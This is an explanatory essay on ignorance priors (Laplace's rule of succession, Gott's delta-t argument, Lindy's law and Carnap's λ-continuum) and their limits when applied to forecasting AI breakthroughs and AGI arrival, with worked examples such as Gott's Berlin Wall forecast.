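# Which ignorance priors can justify forecasts of sudden AI breakthroughs

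## Three rules for forecasting from ignorance

An ignorance prior is a probability distribution for someone who knows almost nothing about a quantity, such as how many more years a research field will need to reach its goal. Several forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have used such priors to estimate how likely a sudden advance is, relying mostly on three rules. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in 1774, calculates the probability that the next trial succeeds from the number of past trials and successes. The delta-t argument, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993, estimates a thing's remaining life from its present age, assuming that people observe it at a random moment. Lindy's law states that remaining life is proportional to present age.

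For an event that has not happened yet, all three rules give the same formula. After T years without the event, the chance of going another s years without it is T/(T+s). The formula is so short that its assumptions are easy to miss, but the quality of a forecast based on it depends on how well they hold.

### What the forecaster is asking

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, asks how likely an AI advance is within a given period if the forecaster sets aside everything about how AI works. Davidson imagines a hermit who goes into isolation in 1956, the year a meeting at Dartmouth founded AI as a field. Each year the hermit learns only how much research effort and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task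 as well as any human, at no higher cost. The problem is to work out what probability the hermit should give to AGI arriving by some later year.

Forecasters call this the outside view. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that an inside view would start from how the technology works, and gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which is based on comparing training runs with the human brain. Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the outside view as treating AI as a black box.

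The hermit learns only whether AGI has been achieved, not how much progress has been made, so the setup treats AGI as arriving all at once. A forecaster who uses the three rules therefore assumes suddenness and gets a distribution of dates. Evidence that AI advances are sudden has to come from elsewhere.

Probability here means a degree of belief. The hermit's 10% or 20% describes what the hermit knows and should change when that knowledge does, unlike a radioactive atom's physical chance of decaying in the next minute, which is the same whatever anyone knows. A prior is the set of degrees of belief someone holds before looking at the evidence. Updating means multiplying the weight on each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the weights add up to one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*,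 liken the prior to the non-logical axioms of a deductive system. Every forecast needs a prior, so a forecaster who claims total ignorance has still chosen one.

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The trial unit is whatever the forecaster counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a 1% rise in the computing power behind the largest AI system. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, such as all the technologies that serious scientific fields have set out to build.

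### The rule of succession

Laplace imagined drawing from an urn of black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and putting each ball back before drawing the next. If a black ball counts as success, every trial succeeds with the same probability p, the fraction of black balls. Laplace's prior for p is uniform, with equal weight on every value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the first n trials all fail. A given p made that run of failures probable to the degree (1−p)ⁿ, so updating multiplies the flat prior by (1−p)ⁿ. The area under that curve is 1/(n+1), and rescaling therefore gives the density (n+1)(1−p)ⁿ. High values of p have lost nearly all their weight. To find the chance that the next m trials fail too, average (1−p)ᵐ over this density:

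∫₀¹ (n+1)(1−p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

With m = 1, the chance of another failure is (n+1)/(n+2), which leaves 1/(n+2) for success. If s of the n trials had succeeded, the same steps would give the general rule that the next trial succeeds with probability (s+1)/(n+2). It is as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the count began.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the same formula without calculus, using billiard balls. A marker ball is rolled first and left where it stops. Each later ball counts as a success if it stops to the left of the marker and as a failure if it stops to the right. The marker is equally likely to stop anywhere, so the unknown success rate has a uniform prior. After n failures and no successes, the marker is the leftmost of n+1 balls. Before any ball is rolled, each is equally likely to end up leftmost, so the marker has a 1/(n+1)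 chance of being leftmost among the first n+1 balls and a 1/(n+m+1) chance of still being leftmost after m more. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the chance that m more failures follow the first n, which is (n+1)/(n+m+1).

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, point out that after n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is exactly one half when m = n+1. After ten failures, for example, success within the next eleven trials is an even bet. They also stress that the chance of unbroken failure shrinks to zero as m grows, so the rule gives zero probability to success never happening, however many failures have already occurred. A forecaster who applies the bare rule to AGI therefore assumes from the start that AGI has zero probability of being impossible.

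The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and his co-authors quote at length, thought the rule was correct for someone who knows only the count of instances, but added that people almost always know more. Laplace's own sunrise example and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's objections to the rule also depend on what people know beyond the count.

### Shrinking the trials

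Laplace's rule needs a count of trials, which is clear for draws from an urn but not for years without an invention. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with a fictional region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the decade as one failed trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of staying quiet. Her assistant Byron applies the same rule to the same record but counts each year as a failed trial, and gets 11/21, about 52%.

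Before any data came in, Ada's uniform prior gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2. Byron's gave a quiet first year a chance of 1/2, a quiet second year 2/3, a quiet third year 3/4 and so on, which multiplies out to 1/11 for the whole decade. Putting equal weight on every success rate per trial is not neutral, because it assumes a particular trial length.

One way out is to cut time ever finer, an idea that Sevilla and Erdil credit to Eric Neyman. Divide each year into k trials. T quiet years are then kT failures, and the next s years hold ks trials, so the chance that they all fail is

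(kT+1)/(kT+ks+1) = (T+1/k)/(T+s+1/k)

As k grows, 1/k approaches zero, leaving T/(T+s). This limit depends only on the ratio of the forecast period to the quiet period, so the choice of trial unit no longer matters, and a forecaster can measure both periods in years, days or centuries without changing the answer.

This convenient formula has a drawback. If each year contains k trials, the forecaster's initial probability of an uneventful first year is 1/(k+1), which goes to zero as the trials get shorter. In the limit, the forecaster starts out expecting the event almost at once, and the forecast depends entirely on the T years in which it didn't happen. In continuous terms, this is a flat prior over all hazard rates from zero up, with no upper limit. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula misleads when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait and the quiet period is still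 short. They also advise against using it to forecast much further ahead than the record reaches back. Both warnings apply to AI, where some of the records are only a few years long.

The formula also works for recurring events, with T counted from the last occurrence. The occurrence that starts the count adds no information, because the forecaster chose to start there. Sevilla and Erdil apply this to Chile, where the latest earthquake of magnitude 8 or more had struck seven years earlier. The formula gives a 52% chance of another in the next seven and a half years. Adding the dates of the two previous quakes, 2010 and 2014, raised the estimate to about 62%. Using only the last date therefore discards information when several are known, as they are in the history of AI.

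### The delta-t argument

Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, starts from the observer and reasons that nobody should expect to come upon a thing at a special moment in its existence. He is best known for applying this to the Berlin Wall. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, sets out the steps of Gott's argument so that he can criticise them.

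Let r be the fraction of a thing's total life that has passed when someone observes it. If the moment of observation is not special, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The ratio of future to past is (1−r)/r, which is at least Y whenever r is at most 1/(1+Y). So the chance that the thing's remaining life is at least Y times its present age is 1/(1+Y). If its age is T years, setting Y = s/T gives a chance of T/(T+s) that it lasts at least s more years. In AI forecasting, the thing is a period without the event, such as the years without AGI or the years since the last big invention.

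The argument seems to use no prior, and Caves objects to that. Its premise is about ages given a lifetime, and says that we are equally likely to observe the thing at any moment in a life of length L. The forecast is about lifetimes given an age, which can't be derived from the premise without a prior over lifetimes. Gott accepted a version with a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of L, so that the weight falls as 1/L. The chance of observing the thing at exactly its present age T also falls as 1/L, since a longer life has more moments in it. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives a density for L of T/L² for every L above T, so the probability that L exceeds T+s is T/(T+s).

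Caves also rejects this repair, but it shows that Gott's argument belongs to the same family as Laplace's. Sevilla and Erdil remark in a note that the extra success in their formula has the same effect as assuming that an observer is equally likely to look at any time. One derivation assumes ignorance about hazard rates and the other about lifetimes and moments of observation, but both give the same result.

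### Lindy's law and the Pareto distribution

Benoît Mandelbrot named Lindy's law in 1982, after an anecdote about the regulars of Lindy's delicatessen and the careers of comedians. The fullest mathematical account is Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023), which separates a broad version, in which older things merely have longer expected futures, from narrow versions, in which the future is a fixed multiple of the past.

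The narrow versions require a Pareto distribution. Something that has reached age T then has a (T/(T+s))^α chance of lasting s more years, and a larger exponent α makes the tail fall faster. When α = 1, the chance is again T/(T+s), and the median further life equals the present age.

Mandelbrot's own wording concerned the mean further life, which equals the present age when α = 2. As Ord points out, the mean and median further life cannot both equal the present age. At α = 2 the median is only about 41% of the age. At α = 1 the mean is infinite, because the stretch from ten to a hundred times the present age adds roughly as much to it as the stretch from a hundred to a thousand, and so does every later tenfold stretch. An infinite mean does not imply that the event is expected never to happen, but it is useless as a summary, so forecasts of this kind should be given as medians or as chances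 by a date.

Forecasters also need care when borrowing exponents from other papers, because definitions differ. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024), a study of how long signals from alien technology might last, uses the exponent of the probability density instead of the survival curve, which makes it larger by one. It finds that the mean version of Lindy's law needs an exponent above 2 and the median version an exponent above 1. In Ord's convention, these thresholds are 1 and 0.

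Take a thing that has lasted 10 years, with nothing else known about it. At α = 1 it has a 50% chance of lasting 10 more. It has a 25% chance of ending within 3 years and 4 months, since 10/(10+3⅓) is 75%. It also has a 25% chance of lasting more than 30 further years and a 10% chance of lasting more than 90. If it does last another 10 years, the median moves too, and the 20-year-old thing has an even chance of 20 more. The neighbouring rules give noticeably different answers for the same object:

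| Rule applied to a thing 10 years old | Chance of lasting 10 more years | Median further life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule of succession, trials of a decade | 67% | 20 years |
| Rule of succession, trials of a year | 52% | 11 years |
| T/(T+s): vanishing trials, delta-t, or Pareto with α = 1 | 50% | 10 years |
| Pareto with α = 2 | 25% | 4.1 years |
| Pareto with α = ½ | 71% | 30 years |

### Why waits might follow Lindy's law

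A forecaster who picks a row of that table should explain why it fits. Ord's paper collects possible justifications, and they do not all support the same row.

Ord's main result is that the Lindy effect can arise from uncertainty about a constant hazard rate. The popular explanation, which he finds in Nassim Taleb's book *Antifragile*, is that some things get sturdier with age, so their hazard rate really falls. Suppose instead that the rate is constant but unknown, with a uniform prior between zero and some maximum K. Averaged over that prior, the chance of surviving to time t is (1−e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which is soon close to 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with α = 1. Each additional year of survival is evidence against the high rates, so the observer's estimate falls even though the object hasn't changed. This is Laplace's urn in continuous time, and it is the mechanism closest to what a forecaster of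 AGI could claim, which is that there is some yearly chance of success and nobody knows its size.

The same mathematics describes a mixed population whose fragile members drop out early. For example, radioactive isotopes follow the law as a group, although no single isotope does.

Ord then lets the hazard rate rise. If it grows as a power β of time, with its overall scale still unknown, the tail is again Pareto, now with α = β+1. This matters for AI because effort has grown. If the yearly chance of success rises in proportion to the field's age, α is 2, and for a field 70 years old the median further wait drops from 70 years to about 29. If the hazard rate grows exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears, which Ord offers as a possible reason why human lifespans do not show it. The effect also fades if the forecaster is certain that the rate lies above some positive floor. So a forecaster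 who thinks the yearly chance of a breakthrough tracks a quantity that multiplies every year should not apply Lindy's law to calendar years. Counting each fixed percentage rise in that quantity as one trial makes the trials arrive at a steady rate again.

Taleb has suggested a random walk, in which a thing's robustness moves up and down by chance and the thing ends when its robustness hits a floor. This gives α = ½, so the median remaining life is three times the present age.

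The last two arguments Ord collects are Gott's. The first, a prior over orders of magnitude, gives α = 1 for anything at all, but Ord notes that it depends heavily on knowing nothing about the thing in question. Any further fact about what kind of thing it is generally breaks the pattern. The second, the random-moment or delta-t argument, can have a good overall hit rate and still be nearly useless in any particular case. Suppose someone estimated every person's remaining life once a year, always guessing that it equals their present age. Half of all these guesses would be too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of human mortality, but they would be terrible guesses, giving ten-year-olds ten more years and ninety-year-olds ninety.

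Ord also distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in records of observed lifespans, from an epistemic one, which exists only in someone's estimates. Researchers can check for the empirical effect in data on books in print or Broadway plays. AGI has no record of earlier arrivals, so a Lindy forecast of AGI can only be epistemic and has to be justified by its prior.

### Three events, three clocks

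Whatever the mechanism, T has to be the time since something, and here forecasts of AI breakthroughs often run together three different events.

The invention of a new method is one event that restarts the clock. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another of Alexander's essays from May 2026, lists landmarks that led to current language models, including modern deep learning (which it dates to 2010), the transformer (the network design behind today's chatbots, 2017), and training models to reason at length before they answer (2024). Such methods keep appearing, so a forecaster has to decide how important one must be to restart the clock.

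A new method need not cause a jump in measured progress. Researchers size such a jump, called a discontinuity, by how many years of the earlier trend it covers at once, so whether one exists depends on the chosen measure. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which followed a single curve through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets. He argues that new methods in AI have mostly kept progress going when an old method was running out. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and he attributes most of that delay to scaling up.

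AGI has never arrived, so the years without it are counted from the start of serious attempts, which Davidson usually puts at 1956. The difficulty is deciding what counts as arrival. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, where hikers can agree that they were once below it and are now above it without agreeing on when they entered it. He adds that we have already reached the haze, since a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that current systems count as AGI, although he would set the bar somewhat higher. This ambiguity makes the hermit's yearly yes or no hard to write.

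The choice of event and start date can matter more than the choice of rule. At the end of 2026, counting from 1956, T/(T+s) gives AGI about a 7% chance of arriving within five years. The chance is 36% for another method as important as the transformer and 71% for one as important as the reasoning models of 2024. These estimates are for different events, so quoting the 71% as the chance of AGI overstates the formula's estimate tenfold.

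## Laplace's sunrise problem and Carnap's objection

Laplace's best-known example of his rule is a bet on the sunrise. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 in English translation), which grew out of a 1795 lecture, he assumed that recorded history went back five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, and that the sun had risen on every one of them. His rule then puts the odds of a sunrise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1.

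Laplace's figure is some way short of certainty. Ristad (1995) points out in *A Natural Law of Succession* that it makes a failed sunrise more than five times as likely as winning New Jersey's Pick 6 lottery, in which players choose six numbers out of 46. Laplace did not believe the figure himself. In his next sentence he called the odds of a sunrise "incomparably greater" for anyone who knows the principle that governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now stop it.

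Two other examples in Laplace's essay bear on when the rule of succession applies. In one, an urn holds two balls, each either black or white. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. Laplace gives "both white" and "one of each" equal weight beforehand and finds a 9/10 chance that the third draw is white. The rule of succession would give 3/4, because it allows for every proportion of white balls between 0 and 1, nearly all of which are impossible with two balls. In the other example, someone swaps in a new coin before each throw, so earlier throws "shed no light upon the future". A forecaster who counts years without an AI breakthrough therefore assumes that every year is a throw of the same coin, and that nothing else is known about the coin.

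### One record, two forecasts

Suppose AI research goes ten years without a breakthrough in either architecture (the design of the network) or training methods, and suppose no year can bring more than one breakthrough. The rule gives each kind a 1/12 chance next year. Since they can't both happen, the chance of one or the other is 2/12. But if the forecaster asks directly about a breakthrough of either kind, which also hasn't happened for ten years, the rule gives 1/12.

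A forecaster who treats all three numbers as fair prices will accept trades that lose $1 whatever happens. At those prices, a $1 ticket pays $12 if there is an architecture breakthrough within the year. A ticket on a training breakthrough has the same price and payout, and so does a ticket on either breakthrough. The forecaster should be willing to buy the first two tickets and sell the third, which costs $1 on balance. If one of the first two pays out, the forecaster owes the $12 to the buyer of the third.

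In his 1945 paper *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap objected that Laplace's rule leads to contradictions when people apply it to different properties. He traced the fault to Laplace's starting assumption that a thing has an even chance of having any given property. The same probability can't suit both having all of three properties and having at least one of them. In the AI example, the rule starts by giving a probability of 1/2 each to a first-year architecture breakthrough, a first-year training breakthrough and neither, which adds up to 150%.

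That starting point rests on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to cases when there is no reason to favour any of them. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a case. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert ran into it when he calculated the chance of at least one head in two throws of a coin. He listed three cases (heads at once, tails then heads, tails twice) and answered 2/3. Laplace corrected this to 3/4, because "heads at once" covers two of the four equally likely pairs of throws. Anyone can check Laplace's answer by throwing coins, but no one can check whether "architecture" and "training" are two cases or one, and Carnap concluded that people should abandon the principle.

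### Carnap's repair

Carnap began by fixing a list of k outcomes, exactly one of which occurs in each trial. The logical width of a description, w, is the number of outcomes on the list that it covers. If the list is "architecture breakthrough", "training breakthrough" and "none", then k is 3, each kind of breakthrough has width 1, and "a breakthrough of either kind" has width 2. After n trials with s successes, the next trial succeeds with probability

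(s + λw/k) / (n + λ)

Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, takes this formula from Carnap's 1952 book *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*. Before the first trial, the formula gives w/k, the relative width, which plays the same role as Davidson's first-trial probability. The larger λ is, the less the forecast changes in response to evidence. Ristad notes that the British philosopher W. E. Johnson had already interpreted formulas of this type as a weighted average of the observed frequency s/n and a fixed starting value. In Carnap's version the weights are n and λ, so the forecast is the same as if the forecaster had seen λ extra trials before the count began, with a fraction w/k of them successful.

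With λ = 3, ten empty years give 1/13 for each kind of breakthrough and 2/13 for either. The contradiction is gone, because widths add up whenever two descriptions can't both be true, and the probabilities therefore add up too. But the choice of λ matters a great deal. These are the chances of a breakthrough of either kind next year, after the same ten empty years:

| λ | Chance next year |
| --- | --- |
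| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 30 | 50% |
| Infinite | 67% |

At λ = 0 the forecast is the observed frequency. Carnap thought this "hardly acceptable", since after three successes in three trials the forecast would give a fourth success probability 1. At infinite λ the forecaster learns nothing from the trials.

Carnap's first choice, which he called c\*, amounts to setting λ equal to k. The formula then becomes (s+w)/(n+k), which is Laplace's rule when there are two outcomes. Carnap's derivation differs from Laplace's, and the difference explains why spreading probability evenly can mean two different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* works through Carnap's derivation for four individuals that may or may not have one property. The same scheme fits four years, each with or without a breakthrough.

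Four years, each with or without a breakthrough, have 16 possible histories. If each history has a probability of 1/16, which looks like the natural way to express ignorance, the fourth year still has an even chance of being empty after three empty years. The chance would be the same after a hundred empty years. Carnap instead grouped the histories by their number of breakthroughs. One history has none, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has four. He gave each of these five totals a probability of 1/5 and divided it equally among the histories with that total. Four empty years then have a probability of 1/5, and three empty years followed by a breakthrough have 1/20. After three empty years, the chance of a fourth empty year is therefore (1/5)/(1/5 + 1/20), or 4/5, as in Laplace's rule.

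One scheme gives equal probability to each possible history and the other to each possible total, and only under the second do past observations change the forecast. Carnap conceded that the definition of c\* did not by itself justify it, and defended it by its results.

### How long is the list?

The repair makes a forecaster consistent only relative to a list of outcomes, which the forecaster chooses. Someone who recognises ten kinds of breakthrough, plus "none", has k = 11 and w = 10. After ten years without a breakthrough, c\* gives a 10/21 chance of one next year. The table shows how this chance changes with the length of the list, both when λ grows with k and when the forecaster fixes it at 2.

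| Kinds of breakthrough on the list | Chance next year, λ = k (c\*) | Chance next year, λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 15% | 11% |
| 10 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 17% |

Under c\*, a forecaster who can imagine a hundred ways for AI to leap forward is 90% sure of a leap next year, even after ten years without one. Ristad gives a similar example in which the number of elephants on Mars could be anything from zero to about 22 billion, and Laplace's rule for many outcomes starts with equal weight on each number. An astronomer who looked once a day and never saw an elephant would need more than 110 trillion years to become as sure that there are none as Laplace was that the sun would rise.

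Most of this spread comes from tying λ to the length of the list. With λ fixed at 2, the forecast after ten empty years can't exceed 2/12. A longer list still raises the first-year forecast, from 50% with one kind to 99% with a hundred, but most of that difference disappears after ten empty years.

Irrelevant distinctions cause the same trouble. Carnap built his lists from yes-or-no predicates, each of which doubles the number of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster drops the limit of one breakthrough a year and describes each year by whether it had a new architecture and whether it had a new training method. Three of the four possible outcomes include a breakthrough, so after ten years without one, c\* gives a 3/14, or 21%, chance of a breakthrough the next year. If the forecaster also records whether each year had a new world chess champion, six of eight outcomes include a breakthrough, and the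 forecast rises to 6/18, or 33%. Keeping λ at 4 would leave the forecast at 21%, because the relative width, the share of outcomes that include a breakthrough, is 3/4 either way. This is a good reason to prefer the general formula to c\*.

In his 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap accepted that the degree of confirmation depends on the language system as well as the evidence. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how strongly the choice of language can affect predictions. He called a thing "grue" if people examine it before a certain future date and find it green, or if they don't examine it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue, so a rule that applies to any predicate predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

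The same trick works on breakthroughs. Suppose a year is a "hinge year" if it is one of the first ten and has no breakthrough, or comes later and has one. All ten years so far have been hinge years. Laplace's rule gives an 11/12 chance that the next year will be one too, and so an 11/12 chance of a breakthrough in year eleven, where it gave 1/12 before. Carnap's answer was to distinguish predicates that only describe from those that also mention a time or place. This rules out "hinge year", but "breakthrough" has a similar problem. People often recognise a breakthrough only years afterwards, as with the transformer, which came five years before ChatGPT. Whether a year has a recognised breakthrough therefore depends partly on how long ago it was, and recent years will tend to seem to have had fewer breakthroughs than they did.

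### Choosing λ

Probability theory does not determine the value of λ. In 1952 Carnap compared an inductive method to a tool, such as a saw or a car, that its owner may replace after finding a better one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later preferred a more principled choice, made together with the theoretical framework. He had written in 1950 that for any two methods, the first does better than the second in some possible worlds, so no λ can be best in every world.

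Ristad develops this point using the sunrise. Forecasters have to choose λ before they see the data, so they must base it on what they already know. But people are confident that the sun will rise because of celestial mechanics, and no value of λ can express that knowledge. A large λ keeps the forecast near an even chance for centuries, while a small one gives better forecasts for a reason unrelated to astronomy. Ristad argues that if forecasters had to study astronomy to set λ, they might as well skip the counting and predict that the sun will rise.

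Where there are many similar records, though, λ can be chosen from experience. Ristad reports the best settings for compressing computer files, a task that depends on predicting the next of 256 possible symbols. Converted to Carnap's scale, they range from 8 for English prose to 256 for compiled programs, so the best resistance to evidence differed about thirtyfold between two kinds of file. For AI breakthroughs, the nearest equivalent to similar files is the history of other technologies, and the forecaster has to decide which technologies are similar.

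### Does the order of the years matter?

Another objection is that research, unlike drawing balls from an urn, has no fixed yearly success rate for a prior to describe. The best reply comes from an assumption that Johnson published in 1924 as the permutation postulate. Bruno de Finetti made it famous as exchangeability, and Carnap called it symmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap had read Johnson's passage and taken notes on it but had forgotten it by the late 1940s.

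A record is exchangeable for a forecaster if its probability depends only on how many times each outcome occurs, not on the order. For instance, if exactly one breakthrough occurs in ten years, it should be as likely to fall in year two as in year nine. De Finetti proved that a forecaster who treats a sequence that could go on indefinitely as exchangeable must reason as if there were an unknown constant success rate, with some prior over its possible values. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to assume that the outcomes are drawn from an urn.

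Exchangeability does not determine the prior, however. A prior that gives every history equal weight is exchangeable, but a forecaster who uses it never learns from the record. Johnson added a second assumption, that the chance of an outcome depends only on how often that outcome has occurred and on the number of trials. If there are at least three outcomes and the forecaster treats them alike, the two assumptions lead to Carnap's formula, with λ left open. Sandy Zabell, a mathematician and historian of probability, later gave a full proof. With only two outcomes, the second assumption adds nothing, because the number of breakthroughs and the number of years already fix the number of years without one. The yes-or-no record of AGI has only two outcomes, so this argument does not support using Laplace's rule on it.

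Exchangeability is also hard to defend for calendar years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carnap required symmetry only where the names in a language have the same logical standing. He excluded languages whose names mark positions in a structure, and it would also be implausible to assume symmetry where something distinctive is already known about the objects. Years don't meet either condition, because they come in a fixed order and forecasters know that far more people and computing power went into AI in 2026 than in 1956. Using Carnap's formula for AI therefore requires trials whose order doesn't matter.

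### A probability for never

Like Laplace's rule, Carnap's c\* gives zero probability to a breakthrough never happening, and over finite periods its forecast also depends on which kinds of breakthrough are listed. If the first ten years pass without a breakthrough, Carnap's formula for universal laws gives an 11% chance that the next ninety will too when the list has one kind of breakthrough, and a 1.3% chance when it has two.

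Carnap argued that this mattered less than it seemed. An engineer who calls a physical law reliable, he wrote, is betting that this bridge won't be an exception, or perhaps that no bridge in the next thousand years will be, rather than that the law holds in billions of billions of cases across all space and time. Carnap called the probability that the next case fits the law its instance confirmation, which approaches 1 as favourable cases accumulate. That is a fair answer for a forecast about next year, but it is less helpful for a long-range AI forecast, where some of the probability may belong to the possibility that the technology never works.

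The biologist J. B. S. Haldane dealt with this directly in 1932, as Wagenmakers and colleagues recount. He set aside part of the prior for the hypothesis that every case goes the same way, and spread the rest evenly over all success rates, as Laplace had. Let half the prior go to "never". If "never" is true, n failures in a row were certain. If it is false, their probability was 1/(n+1). So n failures multiply the odds on "never" by n+1, and its probability rises from 1/2 to (n+1)/(n+2). The chance of another failure is then

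(n+1)/(n+2) + 1/(n+2) × (n+1)/(n+2) = (n+1)(n+3)/(n+2)²

which leaves 1/(n+2)² for success. After ten empty years that is 1/144, against Laplace's 1/12. Success within the next eleven years, an even bet under Laplace's rule, has a chance of only 1/24. For the sunrise, where "always" takes the place of "never", Haldane's rule reaches Laplace's level of confidence after only 1,350 days. Rathmanner and Hutter favour a broader solution along similar lines, the prior that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which they present as a way of favouring simple hypotheses without ruling out any that fit the data.

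Ristad's own rule reaches a similar result by assuming that most records contain only some of the possible outcomes. After ten years in which the only outcome was "none", his formula gives a 1/56 chance that next year brings anything else. That figure is the same whether the list has one kind of breakthrough or a hundred, so the rule avoids the worst objection to c\*. But records of different lengths get different priors, so the chance of a whole run of years is not the product of the one-year forecasts. This makes the rule awkward for estimating a probability for the next twenty years.

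Haldane's rule is very sensitive to how much of the prior goes to "never". After ten empty years:

| Prior probability of "never" | Probability of "never" now | Chance of success next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (Laplace) | 0% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 3.8% |
| 50% (Haldane) | 92% | 0.7% |

Seventy years without success, roughly the record for AGI, would raise a prior of 1% for "never" to 42%. That seems far too much, and it happens because the even spread over success rates gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Seventy years of failure would greatly surprise a forecaster that optimistic and make "never" a tempting explanation. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a version for forecasters who expected success to be rare. If the first year had a 1% chance, assuming success was possible at all, seventy years without success multiply the odds on "never" by only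 about 1.7 instead of 71. This raises the 1% to 1.7%, so leaving "never" out would barely change the forecast.

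## Gott's Berlin Wall forecast

Gott's forecasting method requires only the age of the thing being forecast, whereas Laplace's and Carnap's require a count of trials. In the summer of 1969, Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls that he had little to go on because he had no special knowledge of East-West relations.

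Gott knew that his visit came at no special moment in the Wall's history, because he was there on holiday and not to watch it being built or pulled down. So he gave himself a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life, when between a quarter and three quarters of that life had passed. The rest would then last between three times and a third as long as the Wall had already stood. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down in November 1989, twenty years after his visit.

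One correct forecast made with 50% confidence is not much evidence for the method. A forecaster who gave the Wall the same chance of falling every year, with an average wait of 30 years (roughly a generation), would have assigned a 47% probability to the same interval.

### Any interval from a random moment

Under the delta-t argument, r, the fraction of a thing's life already past, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls between two fractions a and b with probability b − a. The remaining life is (1−r)/r times the present age. With probability b − a, the remaining life therefore lies between (1−b)/b and (1−a)/a times the present age.

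A forecaster who wants to be right with probability f can leave equal margins at both ends by setting a = (1−f)/2 and b = (1+f)/2. For a thing of age T, the limits on the remaining life are then

T × (1−f)/(1+f) and T × (1+f)/(1−f)

A 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5%, or one fortieth, at each end. When one fortieth of a lifetime has passed, 39 fortieths remain, which gives Gott's factor of 39.

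| Confidence | Remaining life, as a multiple of present age | The Wall in 1969 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1/3 to 3 | 2 years 8 months to 24 years |
| 80% | 1/9 to 9 | 11 months to 72 years |
| 90% | 1/19 to 19 | 5 months to 152 years |
| 95% | 1/39 to 39 | 11 weeks to 312 years |

Gott switched from 50% to 95% confidence, the usual standard in science, when he published the method in *Nature* in 1993. The paper was mainly about the human species. Taking *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old, he forecast that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. He thought the result plausible because *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and the average mammal species lasts about 2 million.

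### The forecasts Gott counted as successes

On 27 May 1993, the day the *Nature* paper came out, Gott looked up the 44 plays and musicals running in New York and telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports that 40 of them had since closed, all within their 95% intervals. He also checked the 313 heads of state and government in office that day. The formula was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case still open, a success rate of 94.55% among the settled cases.

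Three mathematicians also applied Gott's method to Britain's Conservative government. Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, recalls asking Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win it again. He also reports a forecast for the Soviet Union, based on a visit Gott made in 1977. The last column of the table uses T/(T+s) to give the probability, under the formula, that each case would end at least as early as it did.

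| Subject and year of forecast | Age | 95% interval | Time until the end | Chance of ending by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin Wall, 1969 | 8 years | 11 weeks to 312 years | 20 years | 71% |
| Soviet Union, 1977 | 55 years | 17 months to 2,145 years | 14 years | 20% |
| The musical *Cats*, 1993 | 3,885 days | 100 days to 415 years | 2,663 days | 41% |
| Conservative government, 1993 | 14 years | 4.3 months to 546 years | 3.6 years | 20% |
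| White Sox without a title, 1996 | 79 years | 2 to 3,081 years | 9 years | 10% |
| Dow Jones without a record one-day fall, 1999 | 723 days | 18 days to 77 years | 177 days | 20% |

All six ended inside their intervals, but five ended before doubling their age, whereas the formula predicts about three. Six hand-picked cases can't settle much, and a good hit rate over many cases would raise other questions.

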